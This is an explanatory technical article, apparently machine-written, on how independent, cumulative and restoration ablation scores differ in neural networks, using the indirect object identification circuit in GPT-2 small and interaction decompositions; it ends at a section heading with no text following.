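# Cumulative and independent ablation: how the order and context of removals change the circuits found in neural networks

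## Patching, circuits and the two ways of measuring a component

Ablation means disabling an internal part of a neural network and measuring how the output changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies which computations a trained network performs, use ablation to find the parts behind a given behaviour. They can disable each part alone, with the rest of the network intact (independent ablation), or disable parts one after another and leave the earlier ones off (cumulative ablation). The two procedures often give the same part different scores, so the choice between them can change which parts researchers include in their explanation of the behaviour. Engineers who prune networks to make them smaller face the same choice.

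### Components, edges and the residual stream

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the architecture of current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer a set of attention heads moves information between token positions, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither replaces the vector. Each head and each MLP computes an output and adds it to what was already there, so the vector at any depth is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as

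$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ encodes the input tokens and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the sum of the outputs of all the heads in layer $k$. (The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step that makes the real computation a bit less tidy than this.) At the end the model converts the stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, the token's logit. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

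A component is any part that a researcher can disable separately, such as a head or an MLP. An edge is a connection from one component to a later one. Since a later component reads a sum of earlier outputs, a researcher can disable the edge from head A to head B by altering A's term only in the copy of the sum that B reads. This is more precise than disabling A, which affects everything downstream. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model and the field's usual test subject, has 144 heads (12 in each of 12 layers) but some 32,000 edges, by the count in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023).

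A circuit is a subset of a model's components, often with the edges between them, claimed to carry out a particular behaviour. In practice the definition is operational. For example, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a sparse subgraph of the model that recovers a substantial fraction of its performance on a task. More than one subgraph could meet such a definition.

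### One patching experiment

The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model sees "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers can use this task to test whether a particular attention head matters for that prediction.

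1. Run the model on the clean sentence and record the logits of "Mary" and "John". The first minus the second is the logit difference. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and it prefers the right name 99.3% of the time.
2. Run the model on a corrupted sentence with the same structure but three unrelated names, say "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". No name repeats, so the sentence has no single right answer. Save the head's output.
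3. Run the clean sentence again, but overwrite the head's output with the saved one. Everything after the head recomputes from the altered value. This is the patched run.
4. Compare the patched run's logit difference, still Mary minus John, with the clean run's. If it fell, the head's normal output was helping.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give two reasons for measuring the logit difference rather than the probability of "Mary". The logit difference ignores components that merely raise the logits of names in general, and it is a mostly linear function of the residual stream, so a component's contribution counts for about the same whatever the other components do. Adding 2 to a logit, by contrast, can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting level. A head's measured effect on the probability would therefore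 change after other removals even if the head still contributed exactly the same amount. One flaw of the logit difference is that it also rises when a patch only lowers the logit of the wrong answer.

The patched run above is an example of resample ablation, in which the replacement value comes from a real run on another input. Zero ablation substitutes a vector of zeros, and mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over some set of sentences. Zero is an arbitrary value, and Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a constant offset. They switched to means over sentences with three unrelated names. Such a mean keeps what is constant across the sentences (that the head is outputting a name) and removes what varies (which name). But no actual input produces the average, as Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues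 (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*.

Patching can be done in two directions. The experiment above is an example of noising, which corrupts one component in a normal run to test whether that component is necessary. Denoising restores one component to its clean value in a corrupted run to test whether that component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. The two methods can identify different components, as a toy circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda shows. The circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising either one breaks the completion, but denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head doesn't help while the word "Peace" is still corrupt. Restoring the neuron works because its value comes from a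 run in which everything before it was clean.

Denoising has the advantage when parts are redundant. If two heads can each do the whole job, noising one of them changes nothing, while denoising either one restores the behaviour. Roughly speaking, noising measures a component while the rest of the model works, and denoising measures it while the rest is broken. Noising is usually the default.

### Independent, conditional and cumulative effects

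Comparing independent with cumulative ablation takes a little notation, adapted here from Vaidvanathan and colleagues. Write $Y(S)$ for the output measure, for instance the average logit difference, when the model runs on its normal input with every component in the set $S$ removed. $Y(\emptyset)$ is then the intact model's score. The independent effect of a component $i$ is

$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(\{i\})$$

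and its conditional effect given $S$ is

$$Y(S) - Y(S \cup \{i\}),$$

the further loss from removing $i$ when the members of $S$ are already gone. Both are positive for a component that helps and negative for one that hurts. The independent effect is just the conditional effect with nothing in $S$.

Cumulative ablation takes the components in some order $i_1, i_2, \dots, i_n$ and scores each one against whatever the earlier removals have left. The $k$-th component gets

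$$Y(\{i_1,\dots,i_{k-1}\}) - Y(\{i_1,\dots,i_k\}),$$

which is a conditional effect where $S$ is everything earlier in the sequence. Add these scores up and the intermediate terms cancel, leaving $Y(\emptyset) - Y(\{i_1,\dots,i_n\})$, the loss from removing everything. So the order never changes the total, only how the total divides among the components. Independent effects carry no such guarantee and can add up to much more or much less than the total.

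Suppose two heads, A and B, can each produce a logit difference of 3 without the other, and having both adds nothing. Then $Y(\emptyset)$, $Y(\{A\})$ and $Y(\{B\})$ are all 3, and $Y(\{A,B\})$ is 0. Both independent effects are zero. In cumulative ablation, whichever head is removed first scores 0 and the other scores 3. The independent and cumulative scores would agree if the heads had no interaction, meaning that the effect of removing both equaled the sum of their separate effects.

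Counting only the other heads, there are $2^{143}$ possible choices of $S$ for each head in GPT-2 small, and each choice could in principle give a different effect. The independent effect is one of these, and the effect measured in a removal sequence is another.

### The IOI circuit

Many experiments on this subject use the IOI circuit because Wang and colleagues described it in unusual detail. The circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with both numbers counted from zero.

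| Group | Heads | Job in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce a similar signal by another route, using what the previous-token heads wrote |
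| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, pick up the signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend like name movers but lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over from the name movers when those are missing |

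The circuit finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one left over. Wang and colleagues traced it backwards from the logits, at each step patching individual paths to see which earlier heads fed the ones they had already found. This tracing missed the backup heads, which they discovered only after knocking out all three name movers at once and seeing the logit difference fall by just 5%.

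The table makes the backup group look more uniform than it is. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their cut-off for including a head (a direct effect above 2% after the knockout) is arbitrary, and only four of the eight heads behave much like name movers. Head 11.2, for example, tends to copy "John". The circuit consists only of attention heads because the MLPs kept running in all these experiments, so "removing everything else" here means removing the other heads.

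### Faithfulness and two kinds of completeness

Given a candidate circuit $C$ inside the set $V$ of all the components under study, the usual first test is faithfulness: ablate everything outside $C$ and see how closely what remains reproduces the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues measure the gap $|Y(\emptyset) - Y(V \setminus C)|$. For the IOI circuit it comes to 0.46, so the circuit alone keeps 87% of the full 3.56. Others prefer a ratio. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use

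$$\frac{Y(V \setminus C) - Y(V)}{Y(\emptyset) - Y(V)},$$

which is 1 for a circuit that matches the intact model and 0 for one that does no better than ablating everything. Either way the score belongs to the circuit and the ablation method jointly. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that it can shift a lot with choices that look minor, such as whether one ablates whole components or single edges.

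Faithfulness has a blind spot for redundancy. Suppose a model runs two identical sub-circuits in parallel and either suffices. A circuit that contains only one of them is perfectly faithful and still leaves out half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second criterion, completeness: the circuit should respond to further removals as the full model does. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

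$$\left|\,Y\big((V \setminus C) \cup K\big) - Y(K)\,\right|$$

should be small. In the parallel example, let $K$ be the one sub-circuit that $C$ contains. Nothing is left of the circuit, while the full model carries on with the other copy, and the gap is large.

This test is demanding, and 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues had only enough compute to test a sample. Random subsets and whole head groups gave small gaps, but a greedy search for bad cases found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the behaviour itself. The IOI circuit is therefore not complete by its discoverers' own standard.

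Confusingly, other papers use the same word for something simpler: remove the circuit from the model and check that the behaviour disappears. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, set out both senses and adopt the simpler one, partly because testing too few subsets $K$ can give unreliable results. Arora and colleagues score it as

$$\frac{Y(C) - Y(V)}{Y(\emptyset) - Y(V)},$$

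with 0 as the ideal. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) includes much the same requirement without calling it completeness. The two senses are closer than they look. Set $K = C$ in the stricter criterion and it reduces to the gap between $Y(V)$ and $Y(C)$, which is what Arora and colleagues' ratio measures. The simpler test is one case out of the millions that the stricter one covers.

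### Which measurement should decide?

All of these tests evaluate a circuit by removing many components at once. But researchers commonly choose the circuit's components by their independent effects, measured by removing one component at a time from the intact model. When components interact, there is no reason to expect the two measurements to match.

There is still a decent case for the independent effect, because it describes the model as it normally runs. A head that would contribute if the name movers were removed, but adds almost nothing while they work, is arguably not part of how the model produced "Mary" this time. But anyone who wants to switch a behaviour off, or to be sure that it is gone, needs to know about these backup heads. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) takes this second view nearly to its limit, counting a parameter as relevant if changing it affects the behaviour in any ablated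 version of the model. Because there are so many possible ablated versions, a great many parameters could count as relevant.

Faithfulness doesn't settle which measurement, the independent effect or the conditional one, should decide if a component belongs in the explanation. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit with no backup or negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, but knocking out groups of heads showed that the smaller circuit was less complete.

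## Why the two measurements give different numbers

A network small enough to check by hand already shows the disagreement. It has five components, A to E, each worth 1 when present and 0 when removed, and its output is

$$Y = 3\max(A,B) + 2\,C\,D + E.$$

The output is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 with everything present and 0 with everything removed. A and B are redundant, since either one supplies the 3 without the other. C and D supply the 2 only when both are present. E adds 1 on its own. Chen and colleagues call these three arrangements OR, AND and ADDER gates. Heimersheim and Nanda expect OR structures in transformers where heads back each other up, and AND structures where a later head relies on an earlier one.

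| Component | Independent effect | Cumulative, removing A to E | Cumulative, removing E to A | Restored alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

If one removes the components from A to E, the output goes 6, 6, 3, 1, 1, 0, and the cumulative effects are the drops between neighbours:

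$$(6-6)+(6-3)+(3-1)+(1-1)+(1-0) = 6.$$

The cumulative effects sum to the total drop in output for any network and any order of removal, because the intermediate outputs cancel. Each independent effect is measured from the intact network's output of 6, and here these effects sum to 5.

The last column goes the other way: start from the emptied network, switch on a single component and record the gain. It is the toy version of denoising. It is also a conditional effect, namely the loss from removing that component after all the others. (In a real transformer the match is looser. Denoising inserts a value that the component computed while everything before it was clean, whereas a component left on its own in an ablated model has only ablated inputs to work with.)

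The independent and restoration scores match only for E. Removing one component at a time misses A and B, and restoring one at a time misses C and D. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that noising and denoising both recover complete ADDER gates, but only noising recovers complete AND gates and only denoising recovers complete OR gates.

### Interactions between two components

Write $L(S) = Y(\emptyset) - Y(S)$ for the loss from removing the set $S$. The interaction between two components is the joint loss minus the two separate losses:

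$$I(i,j) = L(\{i,j\}) - L(\{i\}) - L(\{j\}).$$

The interaction is 3 − 0 − 0 = +3 for A and B, and 2 − 2 − 2 = −2 for C and D. It is zero for every other pair in the toy network.

A positive interaction means that each component matters more once the other is gone, so removing them separately understates their combined effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an example from GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must complete a range of years with a later year. Removing one early MLP lowers the score by 0.374 and removing the next lowers it by 0.517, but removing both lowers it by 1.107, an interaction of +0.216. Redundancy in trained models is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backups compensated for about 70% of a loss, so removing the original component alone still had a reduced but visible effect.

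A negative interaction means that measuring removals separately counts the same loss twice. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) describes how this happens in the IOI circuit, where S-inhibition heads steer the name movers. Patching an S-inhibition head alone changes the input to a downstream name mover and therefore its output, so the measured effect includes that change in output. Patching the name mover then measures some of the change again. Holding the name mover's output fixed while patching the S-inhibition head made the two heads' separate effects add up to approximately their joint effect.

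In the toy network, a positive interaction indicates redundancy and a negative one indicates dependence, but this does not hold in general. Suppose a harmful output, $-2\,C\,D$, needs both C and D. Removing C, D or both improves the score by 2, so the interaction is −2 + 2 + 2 = +2, even though C and D are as dependent as before. The same happens in the IOI circuit, where Vaidyanathan and colleagues found positive interactions between the S-inhibition heads and the negative name movers. These two groups are not redundant, since the negative name movers do much of their harm by relying on the S-inhibition signal.

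Interactions of opposite sign can also cancel. The toy network's total loss is 6 and its independent effects sum to 5, a difference of 1 that combines interactions of +3 and −2. If the coefficient on $C\,D$ were 3 instead of 2, the independent effects would be 0, 0, 3, 3 and 1. They would sum to 7, exactly the total loss, even though A and B would still score zero. So a sum of independent effects close to the total loss is not evidence that the components act separately.

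### Splitting a joint loss over every subset

Checking all the pairs would not be enough either. Suppose a third component, F, can also supply the 3, so that the first term becomes $3\max(A,B,F)$. Removing any two of the three leaves this term at 3, so every pairwise interaction among them is zero. Removing all three reduces the term to 0, and this loss of 3 is entirely a three-way interaction.

The definition therefore has to extend to sets of any size. For a set $T$ of components, let

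$$I(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, L(R),$$

where $|T|$ is the number of members of $T$. For a single component this is its independent effect, and for two components it is the pairwise interaction above. For three it is

$$L(\{A,B,F\}) - L(\{A,B\}) - L(\{A,F\}) - L(\{B,F\}) + L(\{A\}) + L(\{B\}) + L(\{F\}),$$

which is whatever remains of the joint loss after subtracting the three pairwise interactions and the three independent effects. Any joint loss is then the sum of these terms over all the subsets of the removed set:

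$$L(S) = \sum_{i \in S} L(\{i\}) + \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \ge 2} I(T).$$

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove this for activation patching as their Theorem 4.1. The underlying identity is a standard one from combinatorics, Möbius inversion, and the proof is short. Substitute the definition of $I(T)$ into the sum over all subsets of $S$ and ask how often a particular $L(R)$ turns up. If $R$ lacks $k$ members of $S$, it turns up once for every set between $R$ and $S$, with a sign that alternates with the number of members added. The signs add up to

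$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{k}{j}(-1)^j = (1-1)^k,$$

which is zero unless $k = 0$. Only $L(S)$ itself survives.

For the toy network there is a quicker way to see the decomposition. Let $a$ be 1 if A is missing and 0 if it is present, and likewise for the others. Then $\max(A,B) = 1 - ab$ and $C\,D = (1-c)(1-d)$, and the loss becomes

$$L = 3ab + 2c + 2d - 2cd + e.$$

The coefficients are the terms of the decomposition. Five components have 31 non-empty subsets, but only five subsets have nonzero coefficients in this network: C, D and E each alone, the pair A and B, and the pair C and D.

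This algebra holds regardless of how the network works, because it treats $Y$ only as a table with one output for each set of removals. Those outputs depend on the ablation method, so the same two heads can have different interactions under zero ablation and mean ablation.

### What a conditional effect contains

The conditional effect of a component $u$, once the set $S$ is gone, is $L(S \cup \{u\}) - L(S)$. Expand both losses with the formula above. Every term whose set does not include $u$ occurs in both expansions and cancels, which leaves

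$$L(S \cup \{u\}) - L(S) = L(\{u\}) + \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq S} I(R \cup \{u\}).$$

The conditional effect is the independent effect plus every interaction that links the component to the removed set. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) states this as Proposition 2 for the whole vector of logits. In the toy network, D has an independent effect of 2 and an interaction of −2 with C, so its conditional effect after removing A, B and C is 0, as in the table.

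In a removal sequence, the interaction of a set $T$ enters a component's score only if all the other members of $T$ have already been removed, so the whole interaction goes to whichever member is removed last. If A is removed before B, for example, the +3 goes to B. The order therefore affects the scores only by determining which component receives each interaction. (Shapley values, an averaging scheme from game theory, instead split each interaction equally among its members.) The formula also accounts for the sums 5, 6 and 7. Independent effects leave out the interactions, so they sum to 5. Cumulative effects count each interaction once, which gives 5 + 3 − 2 = 6. Restoration scores count each interaction once per member, which gives 5 + 2·3 − 2·2 = 7.

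Independent effects therefore cannot show which components will matter after other removals. If the toy network also had a component G that connects to nothing, A and G would both have an independent effect of zero, but A would have an effect of 3 once B was removed, while G would never have any. Gong and colleagues prove that other measurements on the intact model, such as gradients, can also fail to distinguish a backup from a useless component. Their example replaces the maximum with $q + (1-q)\,b$, where $q$ is the main component and $b$ the backup. This smooth function gives the same outputs as $\max(q,b)$ when both are 0 or 1, but its slope with respect to $b$ is zero while $q = 1$. The backup and a useless component can then have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect, and only removing $q$ separates them. Total dormancy is an extreme case, and real backups tend to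 leave some trace in the intact model.

Fitting a more flexible model to single removals doesn't solve the problem. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* fitted cubic polynomials with interaction terms to measurements from patching the S-inhibition and name-mover sites one at a time, then used them to predict what happens when both sites change. The predictions had an $R^2$ of −439, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The single-site data didn't constrain the interaction terms, and a refit without them reached 0.70.

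### When the measurements agree

E scores 1 in every column of the table because no interaction includes it. In general, a component $u$ has the same effect in every context exactly when every interaction containing it is zero. (If some are nonzero, take the smallest set $R$ for which $I(R \cup \{u\})$ is nonzero. Removing $R$ first changes the effect of $u$ by that amount.) When this condition holds for every component in a group, the output is additive in them, so each removal subtracts a fixed amount, whatever else is missing. Independent, cumulative and restoration scores are then equal, and the order of removal doesn't matter.

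Additivity has to hold for the group as a whole. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that effects were roughly additive among the three name movers and among the eight backups, but not across all eleven heads.

How far a real model departs from additivity depends on the curvature of its later layers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues consider a single component and its bypass, meaning everything that reaches the later layers without passing through that component. The component's independent effect minus its restoration effect equals

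$$\delta_M^{\top}\,\bar{H}\,\delta_B,$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the clean and the corrupted input, $\delta_B$ is the corresponding change in the bypass, and $\bar{H}$ is the average second derivative of the output measure over the region between the runs. They call this quantity the interaction too, but it has the opposite sign from the convention above: for A in the toy network it is 0 − 3 = −3.

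The expression is zero if the later layers respond linearly across that region, regardless of the distance between the two inputs. Similar inputs also make it small, even in a very nonlinear model, so a low interaction may only mean that the researcher chose a corrupted sentence close to the clean one.

Some artificial transformers are additive. Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights and gives each program variable its own directions in the residual stream, so an operation reads only the variables it needs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 such programs and found essentially no interaction in 99 of them. An interaction can arise in these models only where an operation combines a component's output with something else that the corruption changes, for example by comparing two counts. Researchers use compiled models to benchmark circuit discovery, so a method that ignores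 interactions can perform better on those benchmarks than it would on a trained model.

### Which parts of a transformer create interactions

The interactions come from the operations that read the residual stream, not from the stream itself. The stream is a sum, and if the logits were a linear function of that sum and no component read another's output, every interaction in the logits would be zero.

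**Normalisation.** Before each layer reads the stream, and again before the final conversion to logits, layer normalisation divides the stream by a measure of its size. Removing one component changes the divisor and so rescales the contributions of all the others. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, work out the simplest case, a last-layer head with only the final normalisation after it. If the divisor goes from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$, the logit of the correct token changes by

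$$\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE},$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in what the head itself writes towards that logit. Say the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and removing it shrinks the divisor by about 2%. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 rather than −0.5, because the division has amplified everything that remains.

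The divisor usually shrinks, probably because components tend to write in similar directions. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most, and found that the divisor shrank in 91% of cases under resample ablation and in all cases under zero ablation. Later parts of a network tend to make up for a removal, which is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the self-repair of heads' direct effects to the smaller divisor.

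**Softmax.** An attention head scores the earlier positions and uses the softmax function to convert the scores into weights that sum to one, so taking weight from one position gives it to others. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three positions that have weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0. The head outputs 1. Ablating the score of either of the first two positions moves its weight to the other, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Ablating both moves the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0. The first two positions behave like the earlier pair A and B, but within a single head. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined.

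An attention head computes its scores by multiplying query vectors by key vectors, both derived from the residual stream, so the scores behave like $C\,D$. In an example from Edin and colleagues, an input of 3, a query weight of 4 and a key weight of 5 give a query of 12, a key of 15 and a score of 180. Setting the query, the key or both to zero lowers the score by 180. A gradient estimate of the effect of removing the input is 360, twice the true loss, because it adds the effect through the query to the effect through the key.

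**MLP nonlinearities.** Each neuron in an MLP applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. The simplest such function is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0,x)$, and GPT-2 uses a smooth variant of it. With inputs that are 0 or 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(A+B-1)$ is 1 only when both inputs are 1, which makes it an AND gate. Subtracting that neuron's output from the sum of the inputs gives $A + B - \mathrm{ReLU}(A+B-1) = \max(A,B)$, which is an OR gate. A single neuron can therefore produce either sign of interaction.

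Researchers often treat normalisation as a technicality and hold its divisor fixed. Removing it from GPT-2 eliminated only some of the error. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the divisor with a constant in every layer of the GPT-2 models, one layer-normalisation block at a time, with fine-tuning to keep performance nearly unchanged. The usual shortcut for calculating a head's direct contribution to the logits was off by 49% on average in the original GPT-2 small, but had no error in the modified model. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of ablations through all the later layers, did not become significantly more accurate. Attention and the MLPs presumably cause most of its remaining error.

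### The number of possible interactions

A group of $n$ components has $2^n - 1 - n$ possible interactions, one for each subset with at least two members. The toy network has 26. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and have roughly $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible interactions in total. Measuring one interaction among $k$ heads requires the outputs of $2^k$ different ablated models.

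The architecture allows the larger sets to interact. Softmax uses exponentials, and $e^{x+y+z} = e^x e^y e^z$ multiplies all its terms together, however many there are. If the later layers only squared the residual stream, only pairs could interact, because a squared sum contains products of just two terms. Most of the high-order interactions in a real model may well be negligible, as 24 of the toy network's 26 are, but we can't confirm that by listing them.

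Measuring a conditional effect avoids having to list each interaction separately. Gong and colleagues point out that comparing a head's effect before and after removing the three name movers captures all seven interactions between that head and the name movers (three pairs, three triples and one set of four). But the comparison gives only their sum, so interactions of +3 and −2 can still partly offset each other.

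## How large interactions are in trained language models

Vaidyanathan and colleagues made the fullest measurements of interactions in trained models. They patched attention heads in both directions, noising and denoising, in three sizes of GPT-2 and in models from the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They use terms from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the part that goes around it. Here the cause is the switch from a corrupted input $a'$ to a clean input $a$, and the intermediate variable is a component $M$. As before, the bypass of $M$ is everything else that reaches the later layers.

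Write $Y(a, M(a'))$ for the output when the model runs on the clean input with $M$ forced to its value on the corrupted one. (The arguments of $Y$ are now an input and a forced value, where earlier they were a set of removed components.) The natural indirect effect is the noising score, and the pure indirect effect is the denoising score:

$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')), \qquad \mathrm{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a').$$

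The second is "pure" because the bypass stays at its corrupted value, so any gain must have come through $M$. Older papers can be confusing here, since Judea Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect in 2001, defined it in the denoising direction. The difference between the two scores is

$$\mathrm{INT} = \mathrm{NIE} - \mathrm{PIE} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a').$$

In GPT-2 small, restoring name mover 9.9 in a corrupted IOI sentence raises the logit difference by 2.575. Corrupting the same head in a clean sentence lowers it by only 0.294. Its INT is therefore −2.281, nearly as large in magnitude as the denoising score.

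INT has the opposite sign convention from the pairwise interaction $I(i,j)$. INT is a component's effect while the rest works minus its effect while the rest is corrupted, so it is negative for a redundant component, which matters less while the rest works. $I(i,j)$ is a component's effect after its partner is removed minus its effect before. INT also measures a component's interaction with its entire bypass, while $I(i,j)$ measures its interaction with a single named partner.

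### How far the two rankings disagree

The curvature formula in the previous section implies a bound on INT,

$$|\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_{z}\|\nabla^2\Psi(z)\|,$$

where $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ are again the changes in the component and its bypass, $\Psi$ is the output as a function of the residual stream $z$ that the component writes to, and the last factor is the largest curvature in the region between the runs. So interactions should be small when the clean and corrupted sentences are close, and the measurements mostly fit. The table gives the Spearman correlation between noising and denoising scores across all heads, which is 1 if both put the heads in the same order and near 0 if the orders are unrelated.

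| Task | What the corruption changes | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word, between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names trade places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-Than (complete a range of years) | The first year now ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
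| Greater-Than | The first year now ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

A gender-bias task falls in between, at 0.603. The two IOI rows for GPT-2 small are the most informative because only the corrupted sentence differs between them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also moved the outputs of six heads gradually from clean to corrupted, and the size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

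The correlation of 0.10 counts every head equally, and most heads do almost nothing on a given task, so much of the disagreement could be about the order of heads that don't belong in a circuit. But the next table shows that, at least for IOI in GPT-2 small, the disagreement includes the heads that matter.

Close sentence pairs are not always the best choice, because they also hide some components. When the two names trade places, one of them still occurs twice, and none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 by noising score. One of them, head 5.5, ranks second when the corrupted sentence has three unrelated names.

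Interactions can be almost entirely absent in compiled models. In the 99 of 129 Tracr programs where the previous section reported essentially no interaction, INT was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30 programs, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output.

Interactions also occur in models other than GPT-2. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) reports non-negligible interactions in a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Accordion* (2026) tested a model that runs some of its layers a second time. Removing the second pass of layers 7, 8 and 9 separately raised the prediction loss by a total of 24.65 thousandths of a nat per token, but removing all three together raised it by only 8.07. Across four sets of three adjacent layers, joint removal raised the loss by 15–33% of the sum of the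 separate increases. For layers spaced four apart, the figure was 96–103%, so their effects were approximately additive.

### Head by head in the IOI circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran 1,000 IOI sentence pairs through GPT-2 small, using corrupted sentences with three unrelated names. These are some of the averages, in logits, with each head's rank among all 144 heads.

| Head | Group | Denoising (PIE) | INT | Noising (NIE) | Denoising rank | Noising rank |
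|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

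Head 9.6 is one of the three heads that copy the right name to the output, but corrupting it alone improves the model's answer on average. A researcher who ranked heads by noising and kept the top 26 would therefore discard it.

Denoising, in turn, misses heads that noising finds. It ranks only one of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the top 26, while noising ranks all nine there. Restoring an induction head in the corrupted sentence brings back the signal that a name is repeated, but the name movers cannot use the signal because the sentence contains neither Mary nor John. These heads contribute almost entirely through INT, so subtracting INT to get a "clean" score would remove them from the circuit.

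The sign of a head's INT is only a partial guide to its role, because INT combines the effects of all the head's partners and can't identify which one is responsible. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers, and all four have negative INT, which suggests redundancy with the name movers. But for three of them (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10), ablating all the name movers changed the head's effect by at most 0.02, so the name movers aren't the main reason these heads matter less in the intact model. The same ablation raised the effect of head 10.2, which has an INT of only −0.07, from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2 went from harming the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

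All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with an earlier duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head have a negative interaction, as one would expect where the later head depends on the earlier one. The most negative interaction is −0.503, between heads 8.6 and 5.5. The negative name movers also depend on S-inhibition. Ablating head 8.6 roughly halves the harm they do, from 1.25 to 0.62 for head 10.7 and from 0.83 to 0.41 for head 11.10.

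All these figures are averages, and the values vary a great deal from sentence to sentence. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising score across sentences is larger than the average.

### Ablating the whole set costs less than ablating the circuit

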